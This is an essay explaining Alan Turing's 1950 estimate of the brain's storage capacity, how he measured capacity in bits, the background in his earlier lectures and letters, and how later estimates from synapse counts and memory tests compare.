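# Turing's 1950 estimate of the brain's storage capacity

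## What Turing wrote and what he meant by storage capacity

Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician, reported in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that estimates of the human brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. A binary digit, or bit, is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Turing leaned towards the low end, and thought that 10^9 (a thousand million) would probably be enough for a computer to converse like a person. The paper appeared in the October issue of *Mind*, a quarterly of psychology and philosophy. The figures fill a few sentences near the end of its 28 pages, and they depend on two ideas that Turing introduced earlier, a conversational game and a way of measuring how much a machine can store.

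Turing called the game the imitation game and offered it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the first version, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In a later restatement the machine's rival is a man, and Jack Copeland, who introduced the paper in the 2004 collection *The Essential Turing*, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. Copeland also points out that Turing offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it, so a machine that fails the game might still think.

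Turing admitted only digital computers to the game. This rule is less restrictive than it seems, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, given the right programme. He could therefore consider a single computer and ask whether it would play well if given adequate storage, suitable speed and an appropriate programme. Near the end of the paper he gave a rough number for each.

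### Counting states

Turing defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in. For a machine with N possible states:

storage capacity = log2 N

The definition applies to what Turing called discrete state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. He admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them. The switch then has two states and a capacity of one bit. Turing's smallest example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn at a time. It has three states, so its capacity is log2 3, or about 1.6 bits.

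His larger example uses a human computer, meaning a clerk who calculates by fixed rules, because a machine's store serves the same purpose as the clerk's paper. Suppose the clerk has 100 sheets, each with 50 lines, and each line has room for 30 decimal digits. That makes 150,000 places, each of which can hold any of ten digits, so the paper can be filled in 10^150,000 ways. One decimal digit holds log2 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the whole stack holds about 498,000 bits.

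Taking the logarithm means that the capacities of separate machines add. If one machine can be in M states and another in N, the pair can be in M × N, because every state of one can occur with every state of the other. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two machines' logarithms. Two of Turing's wheels have nine joint states, and log2 9 is about 3.17, twice the capacity of a single wheel. Two years earlier, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the American mathematician Claude Shannon had appealed to the same intuition, that two punched cards ought to hold twice as much as one.

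Addition also allows one to work out a computer's capacity from a list of its parts. Turing did this for the computer at Manchester:

- 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each, or 163,840
- eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits each, or 10,240
- about 300 bits of miscellaneous storage

The total is 174,380 bits. Elsewhere on the same page, Turing gave the machine's capacity as about 165,000 bits, close to that of the magnetic tracks alone, without reconciling the two figures. Both are nominal. According to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1*, the prototype never had more than 47 tracks in operation at once, and it stopped running in the summer of 1950. Turing's figures for tubes and tracks match those that Our Computer Heritage's *Instruction set for the Ferranti Mark I computer* (2024) gives for the commercial successor, which reached the university in February 1951.

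Storage capacity in this sense doesn't depend on what the store contains, so a hundred blank sheets have the same capacity as a hundred full ones. It includes the space used by the programme, because a digital computer keeps its instructions in the same store as its data, and this matters for the labour estimate below. Turing also thought that how varied a machine's behaviour could be depended a lot on its capacity. He wrote that criticism of machines for lacking diversity of behaviour was really criticism of their small stores, and that until fairly recently even a thousand digits had been very rare. But a machine with a small store could still be hard to predict. Turing had put a programme on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a new number.

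The measure does not apply directly to a brain. Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error in the size of an impulse arriving at a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. A continuous system has no finite list of states, so log2 N has no value until someone decides how small a difference to count. Turing did not do this for the brain. In an aside about machines in general, he said that he was assuming some extension of the idea to such cases, and that the exact definition did not matter because he claimed no mathematical accuracy. His brain figures are therefore orders of magnitude, and they rest on a looser definition of storage capacity than the Manchester total does.

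Turing thought the brain's continuity did not matter for the imitation game. He compared the brain with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that is not discrete-state. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a differential analyser would print, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for π, the computer might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, favouring the middle value, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a computer playing the imitation game has to answer as a person might, but it need not reproduce the state of any actual brain.

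### The figures for the brain and for the game

Turing told his readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment. The logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's quoted by Copeland, remembered him writing the paper quickly and with enjoyment, and saw it more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy.

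The figures convert to modern units as follows, at eight bits to the byte. All but the Manchester total come from a single paragraph.

| What the figure measures | Binary digits | Modern units |
|---|---|---|
| The Manchester computer | 174,380 | about 22 kilobytes |
| A store practicable in 1950 | 10^7 | 1.25 megabytes |
| Enough for the imitation game | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10^9 | 250 megabytes |
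| The brain, lowest estimate | 10^10 | 1.25 gigabytes |
| The brain, highest estimate | 10^15 | 125 terabytes |

Some writers put the storage needed for the imitation game at 128 megabytes, as *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) does. This figure comes from rounding 10^9 bits up to the nearest power of two.

The range Turing gave for the brain came from other people's estimates, and he didn't name them. It spans a factor of 100,000, which suggests that the estimates at the two ends measured different things or used different methods. Turing gave no number of his own for the brain, but said he inclined to the lower values. He added that probably only a very small fraction of the capacity is used for the higher types of thinking, and that most of it is probably used to retain visual impressions.

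The figure of 10^9 binary digits is Turing's guess at the storage a machine needs to play the imitation game satisfactorily, not an estimate of the brain's capacity. It is a tenth of the lowest brain estimate and a millionth of the highest. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the game required more, "at any rate against a blind man". The blind man is most likely the machine's human rival. A sighted rival could draw on a lifetime of remembered scenes when answering questions, so a machine competing with him might need a comparable stock, which it would not need against a blind rival.

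Turing gave the encyclopaedia's capacity in a parenthesis alongside this guess, without showing how he had calculated it. His figure is plausible. *Statistics About the Eleventh Edition*, a list of facts about the set, gives its length as over 44 million words. At six characters a word, counting the space, and five bits a character, as in the teleprinter code that Turing used at Manchester, the text would take about 1.3 × 10^9 bits. By either figure, the encyclopaedia would fill more storage than Turing thought a machine would need to pass as a person.

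Turing called a capacity of 10^7 binary digits "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". That was about 57 times the capacity of the Manchester computer, but he thought the imitation game might need 100 times more, and he was counting on engineers to provide it. He was less concerned about speed. Parts of 1950 machines comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he expected this margin to make up for speed lost in other ways.

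Even able readers have confused the range Turing reported, the part of it he favoured and his guess about what the game would require. In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, Jim Gray (1999) said that Turing had estimated human memory at between 10^12 and 10^15 bytes. Turing was reporting other people's estimates, and they were in bits. Gray's lower figure equals 8 × 10^12 bits, which is 800 times the lower figure Turing reported, so Gray's range leaves out the low values that Turing favoured.

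### The fifty-year prediction and the labour estimate

The same figure of 10^9 appears thirteen pages earlier, in the paper's best-known sentence. Turing predicted there that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This prediction does not include the later qualification about playing against a blind man.

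Turing was predicting a partial success, with the average interrogator wrong in at least three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten for one who tossed a coin. Many readers have taken the 70 per cent and the five minutes as the pass mark. Gray, for example, told his audience that a computer passes if it can fool the judge 30 per cent of the time. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) places the sentence last in a list of the questions and conditions that Turing went through, which shows how far it is from the original comparison with the man and the woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the test from Turing's prediction of what machines would achieve by a given date, and adds that the programs of the late 1990s came nowhere near fulfilling that prediction.

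Turing seems to have expected full success to take much longer. In 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he predicted that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed the unrestricted test. It is therefore somewhat unclear what level of performance he expected from a storage capacity of 10^9. He links the figure to a machine that wins three games in ten in the prediction, and to "satisfactory playing", which he did not define, in the later passage.

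He also used the figure to work out how long the programming would take. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of programme a day, he reckoned that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, provided that nothing went into the waste-paper basket. The sum is easy to check:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The result matches the storage figure, so he was evidently picturing programmers who fill the whole store by hand. The match also indicates that his digits were binary, since a thousand decimal digits a day would have produced about 3.6 × 10^9 bits. On the Ferranti Mark I, whose instructions were 20 bits long, a thousand bits is 50 instructions, which is a plausible day's work. Working all 365 days of the year is less plausible, and with 250 working days the same staff would produce only about three quarters of the digits.

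Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed writing a programme to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". His definition of capacity counts blank sheets as well as written ones. An educated machine would still need enough storage for the game, but its programmers would have to write only a small part of what it stored.

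## Where the figures came from and how the argument works

In 1950 Turing gave no source or calculation for his range of 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. His earlier lectures and letters partly explain where it came from. The low figure, the claim about vision and the view that storage matters more than speed all date back to at least February 1947, but the high figure is much harder to trace.

### The trail from 1947 to 1951

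In February 1947 Turing lectured in London on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. He said the memory capacity of the human brain was "probably of the order of ten thousand million binary digits", or 10^10 (*The Essential Turing*, 2004). He thought most of it was probably used for remembering visual impressions and in other comparatively wasteful ways, so one might hope to make real progress with a few million digits, especially in a limited field such as chess. He didn't explain where the figure came from, but he evidently held the low estimate more than three years before the paper in *Mind*.

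The ACE was to have 200 tubes of mercury, each storing 1,024 bits as pulses of sound, for a total of about 200,000 bits. Turing thought this "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow". He gave no basis for that comparison either, and it may have been partly a joke. His estimate for the human brain was 50,000 times the largest store he was planning. He said he had spent so much of the lecture on memory because storage capacity was "the more fundamental requirement". He argued that a machine has to be fast to be worth paying for, but that with a small store it can do only trivial things, however fast it runs.

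He repeated the point in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the Laboratory in the summer of 1948. There he held that a machine's memory capacity, more than anything else, determines how complex its behaviour can be. He listed some very rough capacities:

| Machine | Binary digits |
|---|---|
| Brunsviga desk calculator | 90 |
| ENIAC, an American electronic computer, with a fixed programme and no cards | 600 |
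| ENIAC with punched cards | unlimited |
| The Manchester computer on 8 July 1948 | 1,100 |
| The ACE as proposed | 60,000 |

The entry for ENIAC with cards shows a weakness of the measure, which ignores how long a machine takes to reach its stored data. The Manchester entry may help explain Turing's confidence in the engineers, because by the time of the 1950 paper he put that computer's capacity at 174,380 bits, nearly 160 times the figure in the entry.

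In the same summer I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wanted to know how many neurons, or nerve cells, the brain contains. Turing and Good (1948) wrote to each other about it between July and September. In a letter of about 28 July, Turing (1948) said he had repeatedly looked for the number in neurology books without finding it. He estimated between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^9 neurons from a diagram in the latest edition of Starling, a physiology textbook. He added that many physiologists gave answers from 10^7 to 10^11. In September Turing (1948) was glad that his estimate had not been too far wrong.

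These are counts of cells, not bits, and the experts' counts differed by a factor of 10,000 even before anyone asked how much a neuron could store. Turing had put the brain's capacity at 10^10 in 1947, more than a year before he looked for a neuron count on Good's behalf, so his figure probably didn't rest on a careful count of his own.

Nobody knew what the unit of memory was, either. On 27 October 1949 Dorothy Emmet, the professor of philosophy at Manchester, held a seminar on minds and computers. Turing attended with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and J. Z. Young, a zoologist who studied nervous systems. Copeland edited the minutes as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Young said that an octopus with a certain centre of cells cut out remembers a simple trick for five or six minutes instead of the usual eight to ten days. That seemed to suggest that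 memory has a definite place. But Jefferson pointed out that people keep their memories when part of the brain is removed, and he admitted that no one had any idea where the stores were. Young himself thought that the whole brain stored memories, and that the idea of a limited space for memory was false.

Newman replied that there must be some limit to how much of a brain one could cut away, though he thought the remaining tissue might take over up to that point by some kind of compression. Jefferson agreed, and asked what the last remaining cells had been doing in the meantime. His question matters for any estimate of capacity, because a brain that can compress its memories into less tissue must have had spare room.

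Near the end of the meeting, Young said he could form no picture of how memories are stored. Turing suggested that a machine containing model neurons might help, then asked what one could take as the model cells. So a year before he published a range in bits, he was still asking a physiologist what the storage element might be. Most of the main speakers met for at least one more evening, according to *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, a blog post about the seminar. Its author thinks one participant's obtuseness may well have provoked Turing to write the 1950 paper.

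The unnamed estimates may have come from the American side of the same discussion. One of the Manchester group wrote about that evening to the neurologist Warren McCulloch, who, according to another post, *jots and tittles*, was trying to use the new idea of a storage bit as a model for human memory. In a letter of November 1946, which Copeland quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann called the human nervous system "the most complicated object under the sun" and recommended starting with something simpler, the viruses that infect bacteria. He estimated that such a virus had six million atoms, grouped into a few hundred thousand mechanical elements. Like the neuron count, this is a count of parts, and converting it into a storage capacity requires an assumption about how many bits each part can hold.

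Turing returned to the subject after the paper appeared, writing to Young on 8 February 1951 about the brain's structure and storage capacity (Turing 1951). He said he was very far from wanting to ask anatomical questions, and would leave them until he had a fairly definite theory of how the brain did things. He was working on embryology instead, partly because an embryo must be able to grow whatever structure the brain has. Young had told him that neurons grow when stimulated, and Turing thought this might allow them to form particular circuits.

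That May he gave a talk on BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He told listeners that imitating anything as complicated as a human brain would probably take a machine "at least a hundred times as large" as the one at Manchester. A hundred times his 1950 total for that machine is about 1.7 × 10^7 bits, but 10^9 bits is nearly 6,000 times that total. The two statements are consistent only because he said "at least". He may also have meant physical size, because he added that a machine no bigger than the existing one would do if storage techniques improved enough.

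Turing regarded the shortage of storage as the lesser difficulty. He compared the programmer to someone stuck on a desert island trying to write about family life on Mars. The writer doesn't have enough paper, but more paper wouldn't help much, because the writer has no idea what to write.

### Reconstructing the two ends

Turing published no derivation of 10^10 or 10^15, so what follows is reconstruction.

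The simplest way to reach the low end, 10^10 bits, is to assume that there are 10^10 neurons, a number within the physiologists' range, and that each holds one bit, for firing or not firing. Turing's own count was smaller, between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^9 neurons, so each would have to hold between about 3 and 33 bits to reach the same total.

The artificial networks in *Intelligent Machinery* happen to give a number of this size. Turing imagined a large set of identical units wired together at random, each with two possible states and two inputs from other units. He considered this about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons. He then described a version that a teacher could train by changing the connections. Each connection could pass signals on with 0 and 1 exchanged, turn every signal into 1, or alternate between these two behaviours, starting with either.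 That makes four settings, or two bits. A unit therefore accounts for one bit in its own state and four in its two connections:

3 × 10^9 neurons × 5 bits = 1.5 × 10^10 bits

This calculation uses the high end of Turing's neuron estimate, and the low end would give a tenth as much. Because the report came after 1947, the calculation can't show how he arrived at 10^10 that year, but it suggests that his understanding of the brain gave him no reason to abandon the figure.

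Real neurons have far more than two inputs, and counting those inputs is the easiest way to reach the high estimates. If there are 10^11 neurons, the highest of the physiologists' figures, and each has 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, then the brain holds 10^14 bits at one bit per synapse and 10^15 at ten. On this reading, the low estimates came from counting neurons and the high ones from counting synapses.

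Other methods also give a range of 10^10 to 10^15 bits. The estimators may have disagreed mainly about the number of neurons, since 10^7 neurons at 1,000 bits each gives 10^10 bits, and 10^11 neurons at 10,000 bits each gives 10^15. Or they may have started from how much a person takes in over a lifetime. Sixty years is about 1.9 × 10^9 seconds, so a brain that fills up steadily over that time takes in about 5 bits a second if it holds 10^10 bits, and about 500,000 a second if it holds 10^15. Someone who believed that we keep a good part of what we see would end up near the top of the range. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which of these methods Turing's sources used.

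### The argument

Turing moved from the brain to the imitation game in a few sentences and did not number his steps. Set out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. One can treat the brain as a store with a finite number of distinguishable states.
2. The low estimates of its capacity, near 10^10 bits, are right.
3. Most of that capacity serves vision.
4. Conversation needs only a small part of the rest.
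5. Existing machines are fast enough.

It follows that a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage could play the game, given the right programme. This conclusion depends mainly on the premises about the brain's capacity and how much of it vision uses. If the brain holds 10^10 bits and vision takes nine tenths of them, everything else a person remembers fits into 10^9 bits. If the brain holds 10^15 bits, the same proportion leaves 10^14, and Turing would need another reason to think that conversation uses only a hundred-thousandth of that.

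### Can one count the states of a continuous brain?

Turing grew more doubtful that the brain was digital. In the 1947 lecture he counted brains among digital computing machines, the only ones he knew of that worked without a clock. In 1948 he classed the brain as "probably" continuous, though very similar to much discrete machinery. He added that nature had no reason to make brains truly discrete, because discreteness helps only the theorist. By 1950 he was certain that the nervous system was not a discrete-state machine, and he listed its continuity among the objections to his own view.

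The objection threatens the figures as well as the game, since a brain with infinitely many states would have no definite capacity.

Turing replied with the example of the differential analyser. A digital computer could imitate its answer for π by choosing at random among five values. That choice takes at most log2 5, or about 2.3 bits, however finely the analyser's parts can move, so the reply is a good defence of the imitation game.

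Turing's reply leaves the brain's capacity undetermined, because one can't tell from the analyser's typed answers how much the machine holds. The analyser is also an easy example, because its answer for π doesn't depend on anything that happened to it years ago. A person's answers often do depend on such events, and the reply gives no way to tell how much of a person's past a convincing imitator has to store.

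The 1947 lecture contains a better answer to the counting problem, although Turing was discussing mercury tubes. A wave in mercury is continuous, and heat disturbs it on every trip down the tube. Turing worked out that the tube can still store N different signals under two conditions. First, the engineer must be able to assign each signal its own set of wave shapes, with the sets far enough apart that they don't overlap even after noise blurs their edges. Second, the circuit at the end of the tube must push every blurred wave back into the set it came from. The tube then preserves which of the N signals went in, and its capacity is log2 N bits. A continuous wave could hold 1,024 bits in this way.

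The same rule would give a brain a finite capacity, so continuity alone doesn't make premise 1 false. But applying the rule requires knowing what the brain stores its memories in, how noisy that medium is and what restores a memory that has begun to drift. Young and Jefferson couldn't tell Turing any of this in 1949. He was justified in assuming that a number exists, but he had little evidence for what it was.

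In the 1951 broadcast, Turing admitted one further assumption, that a computer can imitate a brain only if the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. He conceded that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics that no such prediction was possible even in theory. The example of the differential analyser is relevant here too, since a computer that chooses at random can give the right sort of answer without predicting the exact one.

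### What Turing had for the other premises

Turing offered only his inclination in support of the low estimates. His letter to Good suggests a reason. The middle of his neuron estimate, on a logarithmic scale, is about 10^9. With that many neurons, a capacity of 10^10 bits requires ten bits per neuron, whereas 10^15 requires a million. A million bits must have seemed excessive to someone who pictured a neuron as a simple switch with a few adjustable connections. This favors the low estimates only if that picture is right, and Turing had no measurements to support it.

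Turing gave even less support for his claim about vision. He made it in 1947 and again in 1950, both times with "probably" and without evidence. Perhaps it seemed obvious to him that scenes take up more room than sentences. The nearest thing to evidence in the 1950 paper is his mention of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, but he used her example to argue that one could educate a machine without eyes or legs, provided that teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. Keller's education shows that a person can learn to converse without seeing, but not how a sighted person's memory divides between pictures and everything else.

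Two years earlier, Turing had been less confident about conversation. In *Intelligent Machinery* he listed five fields in which a brain without a body might exercise its powers: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, because it is the most human, but it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". The imitation game requires the ability to learn a language. Keller's case partly resolves this worry, since she could not see or hear but could still touch things and move among them.

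Turing had little basis for estimating how much storage conversation needs beyond the comparison with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His own design for a learning machine allows a rough check. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture of about 1951, he proposed that the machine keep a list of every statement made to it or by it, along with its moves in games and several indexes. At five bits a character and six characters a word, 10^9 bits would hold about 33 million words. A machine that exchanged 60 words a minute for eight hours a day would fill that store in a little over three years, even with no space set aside for the indexes or the programme. Turing had pointed out in 1948 that a university graduate has had twenty years or more of contact with other people. The machine would therefore need a much more concentrated education than a person's, or it would have to learn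 to discard some of what it had stored.

Turing's thousandfold margin in speed is that of a single circuit over a single nerve cell. But the brain's neurons all work at once, while the computers of 1950 mostly carried out one instruction at a time. If a computer had to do the work of 10^9 active neurons in turn, it would be a million times too slow even with a thousandfold advantage at each step. Turing would have answered that he did not intend to copy neurons one by one. In 1948 he had written that there was very little point in building electrical models of nerves, and compared it to making cars that walk on legs. His margin is then enough only if some programme can produce the same conversation with far less work than the brain does, and he had no such programme.

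A computer also has to find stored information quickly, as Turing had explained in 1947. With three million entries on a single tape, the machine would have to run past a million of them, on average, to reach the next one it needed. Pairs of electronic valves gave the quickest access, but storing an ordinary novel in them would have cost many millions of pounds, and 10^9 bits is equivalent to more than 300 novels of 100,000 words each. The engineers Turing was counting on would have to find a form of storage far cheaper than valves and far quicker than tape.

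## How later estimates of the brain's memory compare

Estimates of human memory published since 1950 range from about 10^9 bits to nearly 3 × 10^20, a far wider range than the one Turing reported. They differ largely because they measure different things. Some measure physical capacity, the number of bits the brain's structure could hold, which is usually calculated from its synapses. Others measure retained information, the number of bits a person has learned and can still use, which researchers infer from behaviour. Others measure lifetime input, the number of bits that enter the nervous system over a life, whether or not the brain keeps them.

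### Physical capacity

Turing's guess of 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 neurons was too low by a factor of about 30 to 300. The usual modern figure is 86 billion, from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who turned brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those that carried a protein typical of neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that this average comes from the brains of four men, a sample so small that the true average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women's brains and got 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure, though the dispute hardly matters for an estimate in powers of ten.

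The number of synapses matters more and is less certain. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives 10^14 to 10^15 as the textbook range. Nobody has counted them all, so researchers measure synapse density in small samples and multiply by volume. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a volume of roughly half a litre, so at that density the cortex alone would have about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses.

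One can also estimate the number of synapses by multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron, but using a figure for large neurons makes the total too high. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that a large cortical neuron can form about 30,000 synapses, and 86 billion such neurons would have 2.6 × 10^15. But BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, places 80 per cent of the brain's neurons in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs.

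The remaining factor is the number of bits per synapse. The best-known measurement comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches, and a synapse with a larger spine is generally stronger. Sometimes one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have experienced the same signals, so if experience sets their size, they should be equally large. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

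The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses. The team found ten suitable pairs of spines in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The spines in a pair had nearly the same volume, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3 per cent of their mean. The largest spine in the data had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

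Bartol and colleagues then asked how many sizes an observer could tell apart within that range. They counted two sizes as distinguishable if the observer would classify a spine correctly 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With the scatter they had measured, each size has to be about 17 per cent larger than the one below it. The number of such steps in a sixtyfold range is:

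log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes

log2 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result doesn't depend much on where one draws the line. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives the physical capacity:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × 4.7 bits ≈ 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits

That is between half and five times the highest estimate Turing reported. Bartol and colleagues gave no total for the whole brain in their paper, but East Idaho News' *Human memory capacity comparable to entire Internet, study shows* put it at about one petabyte, or 8 × 10^15 bits. Storing that much at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, which is above the textbook range.

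### Weak points in the synapse count

The measurement comes from one layer of one region in three young adult rats. Bartol and colleagues called for measurements elsewhere, and noted that paired spines in mouse cortex also resemble each other. But even if human synapses held only one bit each, the brain would still have a capacity of at least 10^14 bits, 10,000 times the low estimate.

The figure of 4.7 bits is also correct only if all 26 sizes are equally common. In the reconstructed block, most spines were small, with a long tail of larger ones, so the average information per synapse is probably somewhat lower.

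A more serious problem is that the multiplication treats synapses as independent, like Turing's two wheels. In the rat tissue, the size of one paired synapse nearly fixes the size of its partner, so the partner adds very little information. Such pairs are uncommon, but nobody knows how many subtler dependencies there are. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) used a similar multiplication to find an upper bound. They called the result a vast overestimate because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a viable brain.

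Noise limits how much of this information the brain can use at any moment. Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so a single signal can't convey to a neuron the spine size that an anatomist can measure directly. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would have to average about 1,300 signals to keep its size as precise as the pairs suggest. At one signal a second, that would take 22 minutes.

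*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws the same distinction for whole networks. Counting possible states gives the information an ideal observer could read from the synapses, but a working network may be able to store and retrieve much less. The paper also notes that a neuron can store information through where it grows a synapse, which a count of synapse sizes leaves out. A free choice among 1,000 places would add about 10 bits.

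Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, modelled synapses that have only a few possible strengths, so that new memories gradually overwrite old ones. They found that when each neuron has a biologically realistic number of synapses, such a network stores about as much as one whose synapses can vary continuously.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects the idea that synapses hold memories. He argues that animals calculate with remembered quantities such as distances and durations, that nobody has explained how synapses could store a number in a form the brain can use in calculation, and that molecules inside neurons are a likelier store. If he is right, the synapse count measures the wrong thing and could easily be too low, since molecules can store information very densely. A molecule with 3,000 bases, the units of genetic code, would have about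 a millionth as many as the human genome. At two bits per base it would hold 6,000 bits, and one such molecule in every neuron would give the brain 5 × 10^14 bits, as much as the lower synaptic estimate.

The paired synapses are some evidence against Gallistel's view. Synapses that share both a nerve fibre and a receiving branch closely match in size, but synapses that share only the fibre are no more alike than random pairs. So experience seems to leave a precise record at individual synapses, although this doesn't rule out another record inside the cell.

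### Retained information

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an essay on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, objects to estimating memory by counting the brain's hardware, because the brain is highly redundant and its many synapses do not necessarily all contribute to memory. The essay favours the approach of Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, who in 1986 used people's performance in memory tests to estimate how much they remember.

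*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) summarises several methods Landauer used. For pictures, he imagined that the brain stores each one as a random code, and calculated that the codes must be 10 to 14 bits long for people to recognise pictures as well as they do. For words, he used a dictionary to estimate the vocabulary of Stanford students and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each word's sound. All his methods led to a total of around 10^9 bits. This equals Turing's guess for the imitation game, but Turing was estimating only what a machine would need for conversation, while Landauer was estimating everything in a person's long-term memory.

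Landauer's total doesn't conflict with a physical capacity of 10^15 bits, because a large store can be mostly empty or full of duplicates. Landauer made this distinction in the title of his 1988 reply to a critique, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

#### Pictures, and Turing's claim about vision

Picture memory is the obvious test of Turing's claim that most of the brain's capacity is used for visual impressions. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* reports that people who had looked at 10,000 images could afterwards pick out the one they had seen from a pair 83 per cent of the time. A simple version of the random-code method gives a small figure for the information this requires. It assumes that a new picture seems familiar only when its code happens to match a stored one, and that the viewer then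 has to guess. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so a 17 per cent error rate means that 34 per cent of new pictures match. With 10,000 codes stored, that happens if there are about 24,000 possible codes, which takes between 14 and 15 bits per picture. The whole set comes to about 146,000 bits, which would have fitted into the Manchester computer.

This calculation is limited because it counts only the information needed to pass the test. The old and new pictures in that experiment looked quite different, so remembering the gist of each might have been enough. Brady and colleagues ran a more demanding study in 2008, which *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* cites as evidence that adult visual memory is surprisingly detailed as well as large. But Mollica and Piantadosi summarise even that result as only 13.8 bits per item. At that rate, filling nine tenths of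 a 10^10-bit store would take about 650 million pictures, which means memorising a new one every two and a half seconds of waking life for 80 years.

Turing's claim could still hold if each scene leaves far more in memory than these tests require, but there is some evidence against this. People often miss large changes to a scene when something briefly interrupts their view. Zheng and Meister also point out that we see sharply only near the centre of our gaze, and that we have the impression of detail everywhere because we can look wherever we like.

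Vision occupies a lot of the brain. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the main receiving area for vision has about 10,000 modules of some 100,000 neurons each, or 10^9 neurons in all. That is about a sixteenth of the neurons in the cortex, and other areas process vision too. But these neurons mainly analyse what the eyes are seeing now, whereas Turing was talking about retaining what they have seen.

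#### Language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much a speaker has to learn about English. They compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning, and counted the difference in bits. Most of their total comes from word meanings. They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, that one can describe a meaning by its position along 300 dimensions, and that each position is worth about one bit:

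40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits

The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, their frequencies 80,000, and the rules of grammar about 700. The overall total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a lower bound of 0.8 million bits and an upper bound of 41 million. The estimate for meanings is the least certain, because nobody has an accepted theory of what a meaning contains. But even the upper bound is less than a twentieth of Turing's 10^9 bits.

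The best guess is close to the 10^7 bits that Turing considered practicable in 1950. It covers only knowledge of the language, but a player of the imitation game also needs facts and experiences to talk about. A machine would also have to store the means of learning and using the language, which the estimate leaves out because a human learner already has them.

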